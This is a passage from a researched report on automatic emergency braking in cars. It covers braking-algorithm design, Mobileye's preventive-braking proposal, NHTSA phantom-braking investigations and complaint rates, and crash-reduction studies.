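TTC gives too little warning when the vehicle ahead is braking. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) simulates a car travelling at 90 km/h, 60 metres behind another travelling at 60 km/h. The TTC is 7.2 seconds, far too long to trigger an ordinary AEB system. Then the car in front brakes at 7 m/s². The algorithm accounts for that deceleration and increases the distance at which it starts to brake to 75.7 metres. This is more than the actual gap, so it brakes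 at once, first at 4 m/s² and then at 7 m/s², and the car stops 4.1 metres short of the one in front. If the driver in front had only braked for a moment, this early response could have been needless.

### Braking late or in stages

To avoid interrupting drivers, a designer can delay braking until steering can no longer prevent a crash, and accept an impact at high speed. A car traveling at 100 km/h then hits at 71 km/h, with about half of its original kinetic energy. Khayyat and colleagues describe a scheme that reduces the impact speed further. At low speed, it brakes fully at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. At high speed, it aims only to make the crash less severe, braking lightly once braking alone can no longer prevent it, then fully once swerving can't either.

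Another scheme in their review brakes at 3 m/s² when TTC falls to 2 seconds, 6 m/s² at 1.6 seconds and 10 m/s² at 0.7 seconds. With brakes that respond instantly, a car using these stages would avoid a stationary obstacle from speeds of up to about 87 km/h, compared with 50 km/h if it only braked fully at 0.7 seconds. From 100 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at 33 km/h with the staged braking, instead of 70 km/h without the earlier stages.

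The earlier stages are milder than an emergency stop but still clearly noticeable. If a driver travelling at 100 km/h intends to swerve one second after the first stage begins, the system will have slowed the car to 84 km/h by then, and a driver close behind will have had to react. Staging therefore reduces the harm of needless braking but does not make it negligible. It also gives the system a chance to stop braking if the driver steers away.

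Designers also have to decide whose escape the software should wait for. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulates four algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. All of them start with what the study calls comfort braking, at 4 m/s², at some point between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They differ in when they move on to emergency action:

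- One algorithm brakes at 9 m/s² as soon as TTC is short enough.
- Another also requires that the car can no longer steer clear.
- A stricter one requires in addition that the cyclist can no longer get out of the way.
- The fourth can steer by itself if braking alone would come too late, and brakes to soften the impact if neither would work.

Each added condition prevents some needless emergency stops but delays braking in some real crashes. The delay matters because starting earlier helps avoid crashes. A 2019 study by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, summarised in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, applied hypothetical AEB systems to records of US pedestrian crashes. The systems avoided a larger share of the crashes when they started at a longer TTC and responded faster, both with late, hard braking and with early, weak braking. Because the records covered only crashes,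 the study couldn't measure how often an earlier start would have caused braking for a pedestrian who was never in danger.

### Mobileye's proposal for gentle, early braking

In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver-assistance systems to carmakers, proposed a more radical change. According to the paper, AEB systems in 2018 typically braked hard 1 to 2 seconds before impact. Their designers accepted more misses to keep false positives extremely rare, and limited the systems to low speeds because a false stop is more dangerous at high speed. Mobileye's alternative, automatic preventive braking, would begin before a collision was imminent and increase the braking force gradually.

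The trigger is a following distance instead of a time to collision (TTC). *Vision Zero* explains why with an extreme case. A car travelling at 36 km/h follows one that is only 0.01 m/s slower. With a TTC threshold of 2 seconds, AEB would not react until the gap had shrunk to 2 centimetres, even though the car behind would have no chance of stopping in time if the car in front braked.

The paper takes its definition of a safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that Mobileye had written for self-driving cars. In RSS, a gap is safe if the rear car could still stop in time when the front car brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. The original rules assume that the rear car may speed up during a short response time and then brakes at a fixed minimum rate. The version for human drivers replaces this with braking of limited jerk, the rate at which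 deceleration changes. The deceleration rises at a steady rate *j* until it reaches a chosen level *b*, which takes *T* = *b*/*j* seconds, and then stays constant. If both cars start at speed *v* without accelerating, and the front car brakes at *b*_f, the safe distance is

*vT* − *jT*³/6 + (*v* − *jT*²/2)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*b*_f).

The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. When the actual gap falls below the result, the system brakes until the gap is safe again, the car has stopped or the driver switches the system off. Mobileye proved that the rear car never hits the front one if the gap is safe to begin with, the system detects the front car and the front car doesn't brake harder than *b*_f.

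If the system limits jerk, a false detection no longer jolts the driver or surprises the car behind. Mobileye argues that engineers could therefore accept more false positives and tune the same hardware to miss far fewer hazards. It estimates that this would eliminate about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes. For that estimate, Mobileye assumes a failure rate of one in 100 dangerous situations, and no road trial supports the estimate.

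Gentler braking also has to begin earlier, so under this formula a designer can't make interventions both mild and rare. Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h and the front car could brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car's deceleration may rise by 6 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 6 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 30 metres, which the car covers in about 1.1 seconds. With a softer limit, a rise of 2 m/s² each second to a maximum of 4 m/s², the safe distance is 75 metres, or 2.7 seconds. A driver who keeps a two-second gap would never notice the firmer system, but the softer one would keep slowing the car.

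A stationary obstacle poses the same difficulty. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs 129 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so the system has to decide 4.6 seconds before impact. That leaves the other road user plenty of time to move, and objects are harder to identify at that distance. Darkness shortens the detection range. Mobileye's product director for AEB says in DVN's *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025) that detecting an object 40 metres away is enough for safe braking in the US standard's night-time scenarios. At 3 m/s², a car that first detected a stationary object at 40 metres could stop in time only if it was travelling at 56 km/h or less.

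### What became of the idea

Mobileye announced preventive braking at a trade show in January 2019, as VentureBeat's *Mobileye proposes automatic preventative breaking to eliminate nearly all rear end collisions* (2019) reported. The company's more recent public accounts of its AEB don't mention it. In the DVN interview, the product director mentions RSS only as part of SuperVision, a premium system with 11 cameras that drives hands-free in some conditions. SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System* reports that the company expects few errors of either kind from a single camera. Individual carmakers may have tuned their cars to do something similar to preventive braking, but Mobileye doesn't present it as a standard part of AEB.

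Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has lasted longer as a way to assess self-driving cars. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to classify traffic situations as safe or dangerous. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations, explains that RSS distances are conservative because they allow for a reaction time in which the rear car may still accelerate, and assume that it then brakes only moderately. Both assumptions make an RSS-based system act earlier than is physically necessary.

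*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also uses graded braking, in a model driver that serves as a reference. The model driver brakes no harder than is comfortable while a danger is developing, then increases braking towards the maximum as the danger becomes critical. Its deceleration rises by 12.65 m/s² every second, so it would take about 0.7 seconds to reach 9 m/s².

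*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) describes a simulation in which a self-driving car predicted that another vehicle would change lanes and responded about 2.5 seconds earlier than a car that only reacted. The early response prevented a collision. Over the period before the reacting car crashed, it also reduced peak deceleration by 31.5 percent and a combined measure of jerk by 58.7 percent. Where there was room, steering away instead of braking reduced peak deceleration by 91 percent. The prediction was correct in this simulation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the car would slow down for a lane change that didn't happen.

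### Why frequent gentle braking is still a cost

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) measured how much a cautious system brakes when little braking is necessary. It tested Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving program, in 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in ahead. The software avoided a collision in every run, but the assessment rated its behaviour "Ultra-Conservative" in 98 of them. Its average deceleration was about 2 m/s² almost regardless of the danger, while the required deceleration ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². In 17 low-risk runs that required less than 1 m/s², it braked roughly two to twelve times as hard as necessary. The braking was gentle, but a passenger or a following driver would have noticed a slowdown with little reason for it.

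Drivers may stop paying attention to a system that intervenes this often. Khayyat and colleagues describe an AEB design from Mazda that tried to avoid even extreme collisions. It calculated a cautious braking distance and warned the driver whenever the gap came close to it. This happened in normal driving, and drivers became desensitised to the warnings. Mobileye expected preventive braking to avoid this problem, comparing it to electronic stability control, which most drivers never notice. But stability control acts when a car begins to skid, which happens far less often than following another car too closely.

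Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car were 5 metres long and travelled at 100 km/h with the 75-metre gap of the softer setting above, a lane could carry about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with about 2,900 at a 30-metre gap. In dense traffic, other drivers would also move into the longer gaps, and each of them could trigger more braking. *Vision Zero* set out to reduce crashes without slowing traffic, and whether preventive braking meets that aim depends on how soft its limits are.

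Gentle braking is easier for a following driver to handle than an emergency stop. *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians* (2023) adopts early braking for this reason. Its system learns about hidden pedestrians by radio from other cars, can begin to brake 10 seconds before a predicted impact, and brakes harder as the time to collision falls. At 6 seconds, however, it already applies 40 percent of full brake pressure, and many pedestrians who seem to be on a collision course at that point will stop or change pace by themselves. The study tested only situations with a collision to avoid, so it doesn't show how many needless slowdowns early braking would cause.

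## How common and how harmful is phantom braking?

Much of the public evidence on phantom braking in the United States comes from complaints that owners send to NHTSA or the manufacturer. When a model attracts many complaints, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. If the problem still looks serious, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024).

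In the main cases involving AEB, the complaints cover roughly one or two of every thousand vehicles. Fewer than 2 percent of the reports about cars alleged a crash, compared with about 7 percent of those about heavy trucks. These figures show that false braking happens and sometimes causes harm, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because nobody knows how many needless stops go unreported.

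### Nissan: braking at bridges and railway crossings

In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, petitioned NHTSA to investigate false braking in the 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogue. NHTSA agreed that September. It had received 129 complaints and Nissan had received 750, according to NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019). Without duplicates, there were 843 complaints among 553,860 vehicles, with 14 alleged crashes and five alleged soft-tissue injuries, such as whiplash and bruising.

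Radar's difficulty with fixed metal structures caused phantom braking in some Nissan cars. Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), a bulletin for dealers, explains that the software could mistake certain railway crossings and metal overpasses for obstacles. The car would first warn the driver, then brake if it still detected the obstacle and the driver had not overridden it by pressing the accelerator. Because the error occurred at particular places, someone who commutes under one of these overpasses could experience it every day, while most owners never would.

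Nissan's remedy was new software for the radar and the driver-assistance computer. At first the company offered the update only to owners who had experienced the problem and were still under warranty. In August 2019 it extended the offer to all 583,175 affected vehicles, including the related Rogue Sport and Rogue Hybrid. It called this a service campaign and told dealers it was not a safety recall. The Center for Auto Safety had already objected in its petition that Nissan was treating a safety problem as a performance update. NHTSA opened its investigation partly to judge whether the campaign was adequate.

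### Tesla: sudden slowing without AEB

The Tesla investigation produced far more reports, but NHTSA concluded that they did not concern AEB. The cars slowed while drivers were using adaptive cruise control or Tesla's more advanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions, but not when these were off, even though AEB runs in both cases. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla about the roughly 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries.

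In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and the car did not stop completely or leave its lane. At the middle of both ranges, a loss of 15 mph in two seconds, the deceleration is 3.4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The ranges extend from 1.5 m/s² (10 mph in three seconds), which a passenger might hardly notice, to nearly full braking (20 mph in one second).

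In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" that change. The reports of shadows also fit a camera error, since radar doesn't detect shadows. But NHTSA did not conclude that removing the radar caused the problem. Comparing cars built before and after the change could have helped show whether it did, but the closing document gives no separate figures for them.

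Complaints rose quickly and then fell almost to nothing. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the investigation, although its opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 instead of 314. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, the total had reached 758, nearly two-thirds of all the complaints the agency received in the case. New complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

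Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowing. These may well explain much of the decline in complaints, but many complaints still arrived that spring, after both updates. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the agency's investigation and media coverage. Publicity could therefore have inflated the peak and made the later fall steeper as it faded. Some owners may also have got used to the slowing or stopped using the functions that caused it.

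NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the decision on 2 July. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The decision covers only two model years. NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025) records an owner's claim that a newer car on cruise control or Autopilot slowed from 75 to 50 mph in two seconds, and did so on several roads. One unverified complaint can't establish how common this is in newer cars, but it shows why the three reports in 2026 can't serve as a count for Tesla's whole fleet.

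### Honda and Volkswagen: a defect or normal operation?

The largest AEB case concerns the Honda CR-V and Accord. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six reports of crashes among an estimated 1,732,000 vehicles when the agency opened the case in February 2022. Two years later, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added newer model years, which raised the number of vehicles to 2,997,604, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* (2024). By then there were 2,876 complaints, 47 reported crashes and 93 reported incidents with injuries, according to Carrier Management. Owners had sent 1,294 of the complaints directly to NHTSA, so many of the others probably came from Honda's records.

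A separate NHTSA investigation covers two other Honda models, the Insight and the Passport. The agency upgraded that investigation too, in January 2025, after reviewing 475 reports about an estimated 295,125 vehicles. Three of the reports alleged a crash, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). The agency does not appear to have closed the investigation or obtained a recall since.

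NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 264 reports among 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas vehicles from 2018 and 2019, with two crashes and eight incidents involving an alleged injury. The 2019 model had the highest report rate among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model's rate was ordinary, so NHTSA continued with the 2019 model alone. Its engineering analysis, also titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), covers 187 reports among 101,066 vehicles, or 1.9 per thousand. The remaining 77 reports concern about 55,000 vehicles from 2018, or 1.4 per thousand, even though those cars had been on the road longer. Owners of the same model in consecutive years are probably about equally inclined to complain, so the difference is some evidence that needless braking was more common in the newer cars.

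Honda and Volkswagen both told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits, while many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Both sides could be right about the same event. If a car brakes for a vehicle that is turning out of its lane, the software may have worked as designed, even though the driver could see that the lane was about to clear. A dealer's test drive won't reproduce that event without the same traffic, or a radar error at a bridge without the same bridge.

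Honda made a similar argument in court. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that a jury found for the company more than eight years after owners first sued in 2018. Honda admitted that its system was not flawless but argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective, and that its owner's manuals described the limitations. The verdict did not establish how often the cars brake unnecessarily, because an AEB system with a substantial false-positive rate could still be legally free of defects.

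### Heavy trucks

NHTSA began investigating false braking in Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks in May 2023 and upgraded the case in October 2025. There are about 250,000 of these trucks, from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Its summary table lists one fatal incident but zero deaths, and NHTSA does not explain the discrepancy. Daimler, which makes both brands, says the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph.

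The trucks came with four AEB systems, so NHTSA could compare the systems on the same models from the same years. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance had similar rates of false braking. Trucks with a competing system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This difference makes it hard to blame the trucks themselves for false braking, or to treat it as an unavoidable result of having AEB. But OnGuard may have a lower rate because it brakes later and misses more hazards, and NHTSA's document contains no figures on misses.

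Paccar's recall of November 2026 is much smaller and has a clearer cause. According to Land Line, it covers more than 6,000 trucks from the 2027 model year, and Paccar had received eight warranty claims and eight reports by 4 November, with no injuries. Paccar estimates that 0.1 percent of the trucks have the fault, which would be about six trucks, fewer than the number of reports. Several reports may concern the same truck, or the estimate may be too low.

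The remedy is also unusual because it shouldn't increase misses. Once dealers update the software, it keeps the radar's correct position and no longer places objects from the left lane in the truck's path. The fault may also have caused misses, since software that misjudges the position of objects on the left could misjudge objects straight ahead.

### Complaints per thousand vehicles

Dividing the reports by the number of vehicles makes the cases easier to compare. The Nissan Rogue had 843 complaints among 553,860 vehicles, or 1.5 per thousand. The Freightliner and Western Star trucks had 347 among 250,000, or 1.4 per thousand. The table also includes Hyundai's May 2026 recall of cars that braked too early in response to real traffic.

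| Vehicles (year of the count) | Population | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue (2019) | 553,860 | 843 | 1.5 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (2024) | 2,997,604 | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | 1.6 |
| Volkswagen Atlas (2024) | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (2025) | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
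| Freightliner and Western Star trucks (2025) | about 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Hyundai recall (2026) | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.1 |

The rates are surprisingly similar for vehicles with different sensors, software and owners. One likely reason is that NHTSA decides which models to investigate based on complaints. A model with 0.1 complaints per thousand would probably never attract an investigation, and a manufacturer might fix a model with 20 per thousand before the agency stepped in. The table therefore covers models with a known problem and is weak evidence about the average car with AEB.

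Tesla's figures need more than one row because the rate depends heavily on what one counts. The closing document lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA (1.7 per thousand vehicles), 3,547 separate vehicles (5.1 per thousand) and 25,900 total reports after removing duplicates (37 per thousand). The comparison with Nissan also depends on the measure. Tesla's rate is about seven times Nissan's when counting only complaints to the agency, but a little over three times when comparing Tesla's separate vehicles with Nissan's total without duplicates.

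### Why complaints are not a rate per kilometre

Calculating a false-positive rate for driving requires the number of needless stops and the kilometres driven, and complaints provide neither. A vehicle that has been on the road for four years has had more time to generate a complaint than one sold last month, yet both count as one vehicle. The Tesla complaints accumulated over more than four years and the Nissan complaints over about three, since the first of these Rogues left the factory in the summer of 2016. For a function such as cruise control, only the distance driven with the function on counts.

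One complaint can also cover many events. Tesla owners reported that the slowing often happened repeatedly during a single drive, according to the document that opened the investigation. In the CR-V and Accord case, NHTSA found several reports of recurring trouble with the same vehicle. The agency counts each vehicle once, which prevents a few persistent owners from dominating the total but gives a car that braked falsely every week the same weight as one that did so once.

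The largest unknown is the share of false stops that owners report. Suppose the average Rogue had covered 30,000 km by NHTSA's 2019 count. The fleet would then have driven about 16.6 billion km, with roughly one complaint for every 20 million km. If one false stop in a hundred led to a complaint, the real rate would be one per 200,000 km, and a car that covers 20,000 km a year would brake for nothing once in ten years. If one in a thousand did, the same car would do so every year. A driver would probably regard a false stop every ten years as a curiosity and one every year as a fault, but the complaints are equally compatible with both rates.

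Some complaints also describe events that were not AEB false positives. A driver may not have seen the pedestrian who triggered the braking, or may blame AEB for something the cruise control did. These mistakes raise the count, while unreported events lower it, and the complaints alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger for a particular vehicle model.

A field study can avoid most of these problems by recording every activation in a known group of vehicles, along with video, speed and distance driven. Several reviewers can then judge each recording independently and note whether the system braked for nothing or for a real object outside the car's path, though they will still disagree about some cases.

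The main obstacle to measuring the rate of false braking is the amount of driving required. At one false activation per 200,000 km, a hundred cars that each cover 20,000 km in a year would produce about ten. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice the measured one. A study of that size could distinguish a fault that occurs once a year in each car from one that occurs once a decade, but it couldn't show whether a software update had reduced false braking by a third. Manufacturers with connected cars are in a much better position because they can collect data on activations from hundreds of thousands of vehicles, but someone still has to judge whether each activation was justified.

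### How much harm does a needless stop do?

The risk to the vehicle behind depends mainly on how much speed the braking car loses before the braking ends. Suppose the following driver reacts 1.5 seconds late but then slows down in exactly the same way. The gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. The results are modest for the events that Tesla owners and Daimler describe, but not for a complete stop:

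| Speed lost by the braking vehicle | Gap lost with a delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|
| 5 mph (Daimler's typical event) | 3.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m |
| 70 mph (a full stop from highway speed) | 47 m |

A driver who follows one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres. That is enough for the first three cases but not the last, in which the rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of about 30 mph if both brake at 9 m/s². This agrees with NHTSA's finding in the Tesla case that the slowing did not reduce the distance to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision. An AEB system can therefore limit the harm of a false positive by ending the braking quickly. Full braking takes about 20 mph off the car's speed in the first second, so a false positive that ends within that second does about as much harm as the worst of the typical Tesla events.

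The calculation assumes that the following driver is paying attention and has equally good brakes. A loaded truck behind a car can't match the car's braking, and a driver looking at a phone may take far longer than 1.5 seconds to react.

A needless stop can also injure people without a crash, because sudden braking throws them against their seat belts. In the CR-V and Accord case, NHTSA counted 93 incidents with injuries and 47 crashes, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no crash, even if every crash injured someone. The same arithmetic gives at least six such incidents for the Volkswagen Atlas, and Nissan had one complaint of an injury without a collision.

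Truck complaints allege about four times as many crashes per report as the worst of the car cases. Unexpected braking may be more dangerous in trucks, or the difference may come from how incidents are reported. Nearly all the truck reports reached NHTSA through Daimler, and a fleet manager has little reason to report a loss of 5 mph that caused no damage. If truck operators report mainly serious events, crashes will make up a larger share of their reports even if a false activation is no more likely to cause a crash in a truck than in a car.

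The crash counts are also incomplete. After a rear-end crash, the police and insurers usually look first at the driver behind, who may never learn that the car in front braked by itself. Such a crash would appear in the statistics as ordinary inattention. The counts may also be too high, because NHTSA includes reports that "may relate" to the suspected defect and has not confirmed that false braking caused each crash. There were between one and three alleged crashes per 100,000 cars and about ten per 100,000 trucks, over all the years that each count covers. Even if owners reported only one crash in ten, the total for cars would be no more than about 25 per 100,000.

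AEB can also reduce the harm from phantom braking. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, describes a 2026 incident in which a car approaching a European motorway tunnel braked to a standstill for no visible reason. The newly licensed driver behind had kept a normal distance, but it took their car's own emergency braking to prevent a crash. Nobody appears to have confirmed that the first car's system was at fault. As more cars have AEB, a needless stop should become less likely to cause a rear-end crash, provided that the following car's system works at that speed.

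### What did the software updates cost in missed hazards?

Neither Nissan nor NHTSA says in the documents on these cases whether the software updates affected braking for real obstacles. In its bulletin, Nissan promises only fewer false activations "in certain driving environments". In its closing document on Tesla, NHTSA tracks the fall in complaints but gives no figures on hazards that the cars failed to brake for before and after the updates. Drivers notice needless stops, but they have no way to notice that a car braked half a second later than it would have with the old software, so complaints can't reveal such delays.

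The Nissan update could have weakened the system's response to real hazards very little or quite a lot, depending on what engineers changed. If they programmed the software to recognise the radar signature of a particular type of overpass, the effect may have been almost zero. If they made it ignore more stationary objects in general, it could have become slower to brake for a car stopped under a bridge. The Tesla updates raise a slightly different concern because they changed the driving functions. If these now react later to slow traffic, AEB can still intervene, but it will have less time and need to brake harder.

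A manufacturer can test this by running the old and new software on the same recordings of real emergencies and counting how often each version brakes in time. Detecting the effect in crash records is much harder. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 Rogues hit the vehicle ahead in a year, and that an update raised this rate by 5 percent. There would be about 1,312 of these crashes among 250,000 updated cars, compared with 1,250 among 250,000 cars without the update. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so a year of records would probably not reveal the effect. Yet the 62 additional crashes would be more than four times the 14 that owners attributed to false braking in the whole Nissan case. The crash rate is only an assumption, but the example shows that a fix for false braking could do more harm than the fault without anyone seeing it in the crash figures.

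### Distrust and switching off

Drivers who lose confidence in the system can give up some or all of its protection, depending on what they switch off. The Tesla driver who avoided the driving function for a month after a sudden slowdown still had AEB, which works independently of that function. Disabling AEB itself would have removed that backup.

Most of the drivers in the Tesla case chose a milder response and pressed the accelerator. Nissan's bulletin also mentions this override, which has the advantage of leaving the system on for the next hazard, but it could become a harmful habit. Someone whose car brakes at the same overpass every morning may learn to press the accelerator as soon as the braking starts, and might one day do so when a car has stopped there. A driving simulator experiment could test this by exposing drivers to different numbers of false stops and then presenting all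 of them with a real obstacle.

VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and small transport businesses, warned in 2026 that mandatory systems such as adaptive cruise control and AEB can sometimes increase the risk of a crash, according to Infostart. It advises drivers to turn them off temporarily in risky traffic, for example when the road is crowded and chaotic or other vehicles are cutting in. VERN accepts that AEB often reacts correctly in a technical sense, but objects that it brakes as hard as it can where an experienced driver would have judged the situation better and braked more gently.

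The objection has some merit, since an early, hard intervention can interrupt a driver who was about to deal with the hazard. However, the advice is weak evidence that switching the systems off makes driving safer. Infostart mentions analyses by VERN but reports no crash counts, number of drivers or comparison between vehicles with the systems on and off. Drivers also remember when AEB interrupted them but have no memory of the crashes it prevented.

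The advice also applies to the conditions in which AEB is most likely to be needed. When traffic is crowded and vehicles are cutting in, real emergencies make up more of the situations the system assesses, so a larger share of its interventions should be justified than on an empty motorway. A driver who follows the advice may also have to look away from the road to find the setting. Turning off adaptive cruise control in such traffic is easier to justify, because the driver takes over routine braking and AEB remains available as a backup.

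The protection lost this way depends on how many drivers switch AEB off and for how long. If one driver in ten disabled it permanently, and those drivers had the same crash risk as everyone else, NHTSA's standard would save about 36 fewer lives each year than the 362 the agency expects. The loss could be larger if the drivers who disable AEB take more risks, or smaller if they are mostly careful drivers who have rarely needed it. Switching AEB off temporarily in traffic would reduce protection less, unless the driver forgets to turn it back on.

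## How many hazards does emergency braking still miss?

Nobody has counted the hazards that AEB misses on the road. The best evidence comes from crash records, in which cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without it. The reduction in pedestrian crashes is much smaller. In some of the remaining crashes, the system missed the hazard, but in others the driver may have switched it off, or no braking could have prevented the crash.

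Misses have several causes, and only some of them come from tuning:

| Cause | Example | Would a looser setting help? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors or the neural network never detected the object | A pedestrian in dark clothing beyond the reach of the headlights | No |
| The detection scored below the confidence threshold | The cyclist in the Openpilot simulation, whom the camera detected with a confidence of only 13.5 percent | Yes, but the system would also accept more false detections |
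| The software confirmed the object too late | A pedestrian who steps out while the software waits for another frame | Partly, if the software requires fewer frames |
| The speed or type of object was outside the system's range | A stopped car on a motorway, if the system works only at town speeds | Only if the designer chose the limit to avoid false stops |
| The driver overrode the system or switched it off | A driver who presses the accelerator when the car starts to brake | No, and more false stops could make this more common |

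A speed limit on the system may reflect the range of its sensors, but Mobileye's account of AEB in 2018 suggests that designers also kept it to low speeds because a false stop is more dangerous at high speed. The US standard will require automatic braking at up to 90 mph for vehicles but only up to 45 mph for pedestrians, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A car travelling at 50 mph could therefore fail to brake for a pedestrian and still comply.

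Most of these causes look the same from outside the car. If a car hits a pedestrian without braking, a witness can't tell whether the camera detected nothing or the system scored the pedestrian just below the braking threshold.

### Rear-end crashes

The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. It combines police crash reports from 16 states with equipment records for 98 million cars and light trucks from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023.

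PARTS had no record of how far each car had driven, so it estimated exposure to traffic from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, assuming that the car's own AEB has no effect on these. For example, if cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year.

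| Reduction in crashes (95 percent confidence interval) | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

The first row compares cars with and without AEB, and the second compares cars with and without pedestrian detection. For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only those with a reported injury, because police reports often leave out the others.

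Needless braking could distort these estimates. If AEB makes a car stop unexpectedly and the car behind hits it, the crash goes into the group that PARTS uses to measure exposure, which makes AEB look more effective. If AEB caused 5 percent more cars to be hit from behind, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be 46.6 percent instead of 49.1 percent. The distortion is probably smaller, because few owners report a crash after false braking, and PARTS cites research that measured exposure by distance travelled and supports its method.

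A study of pickup trucks found a similar result using a different measure, rear-end crashes per registered vehicle per year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used data from 25 states from 2017 to 2020. Pickups with AEB had 43 percent fewer of these crashes than those without it, according to F&I and Showroom's *automatic brakes cut crashes studies say*. PARTS found AEB less effective in full-size pickups than in other vehicles.

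Studies of insurance claims give lower figures. For some driver-assistance systems, PARTS cites reductions of up to 24 percent in claims for injuries to other people. These claims can arise from many kinds of crash, including ones AEB isn't meant to prevent, so the figure can't be compared with a 49 percent reduction in rear-end crashes alone.

Automated emergency braking (AEB) has improved over time, reducing rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. It was less effective in bad weather, on poor road surfaces and with older drivers, and its effectiveness varied with lighting.

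### Pedestrian crashes by day and night

Estimates for pedestrians vary much more. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). This is about three times the PARTS estimate and well above its confidence interval.

Part of the gap may come from what each study counted. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and it left out crashes with no reported injury. Its comparison group also included cars that had AEB for vehicles but no pedestrian detection. If those cars sometimes brake for pedestrians, the comparison would understate the benefit of pedestrian detection. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reported that an earlier PARTS study found a 9 percent reduction, but that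 study used the same vehicle data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

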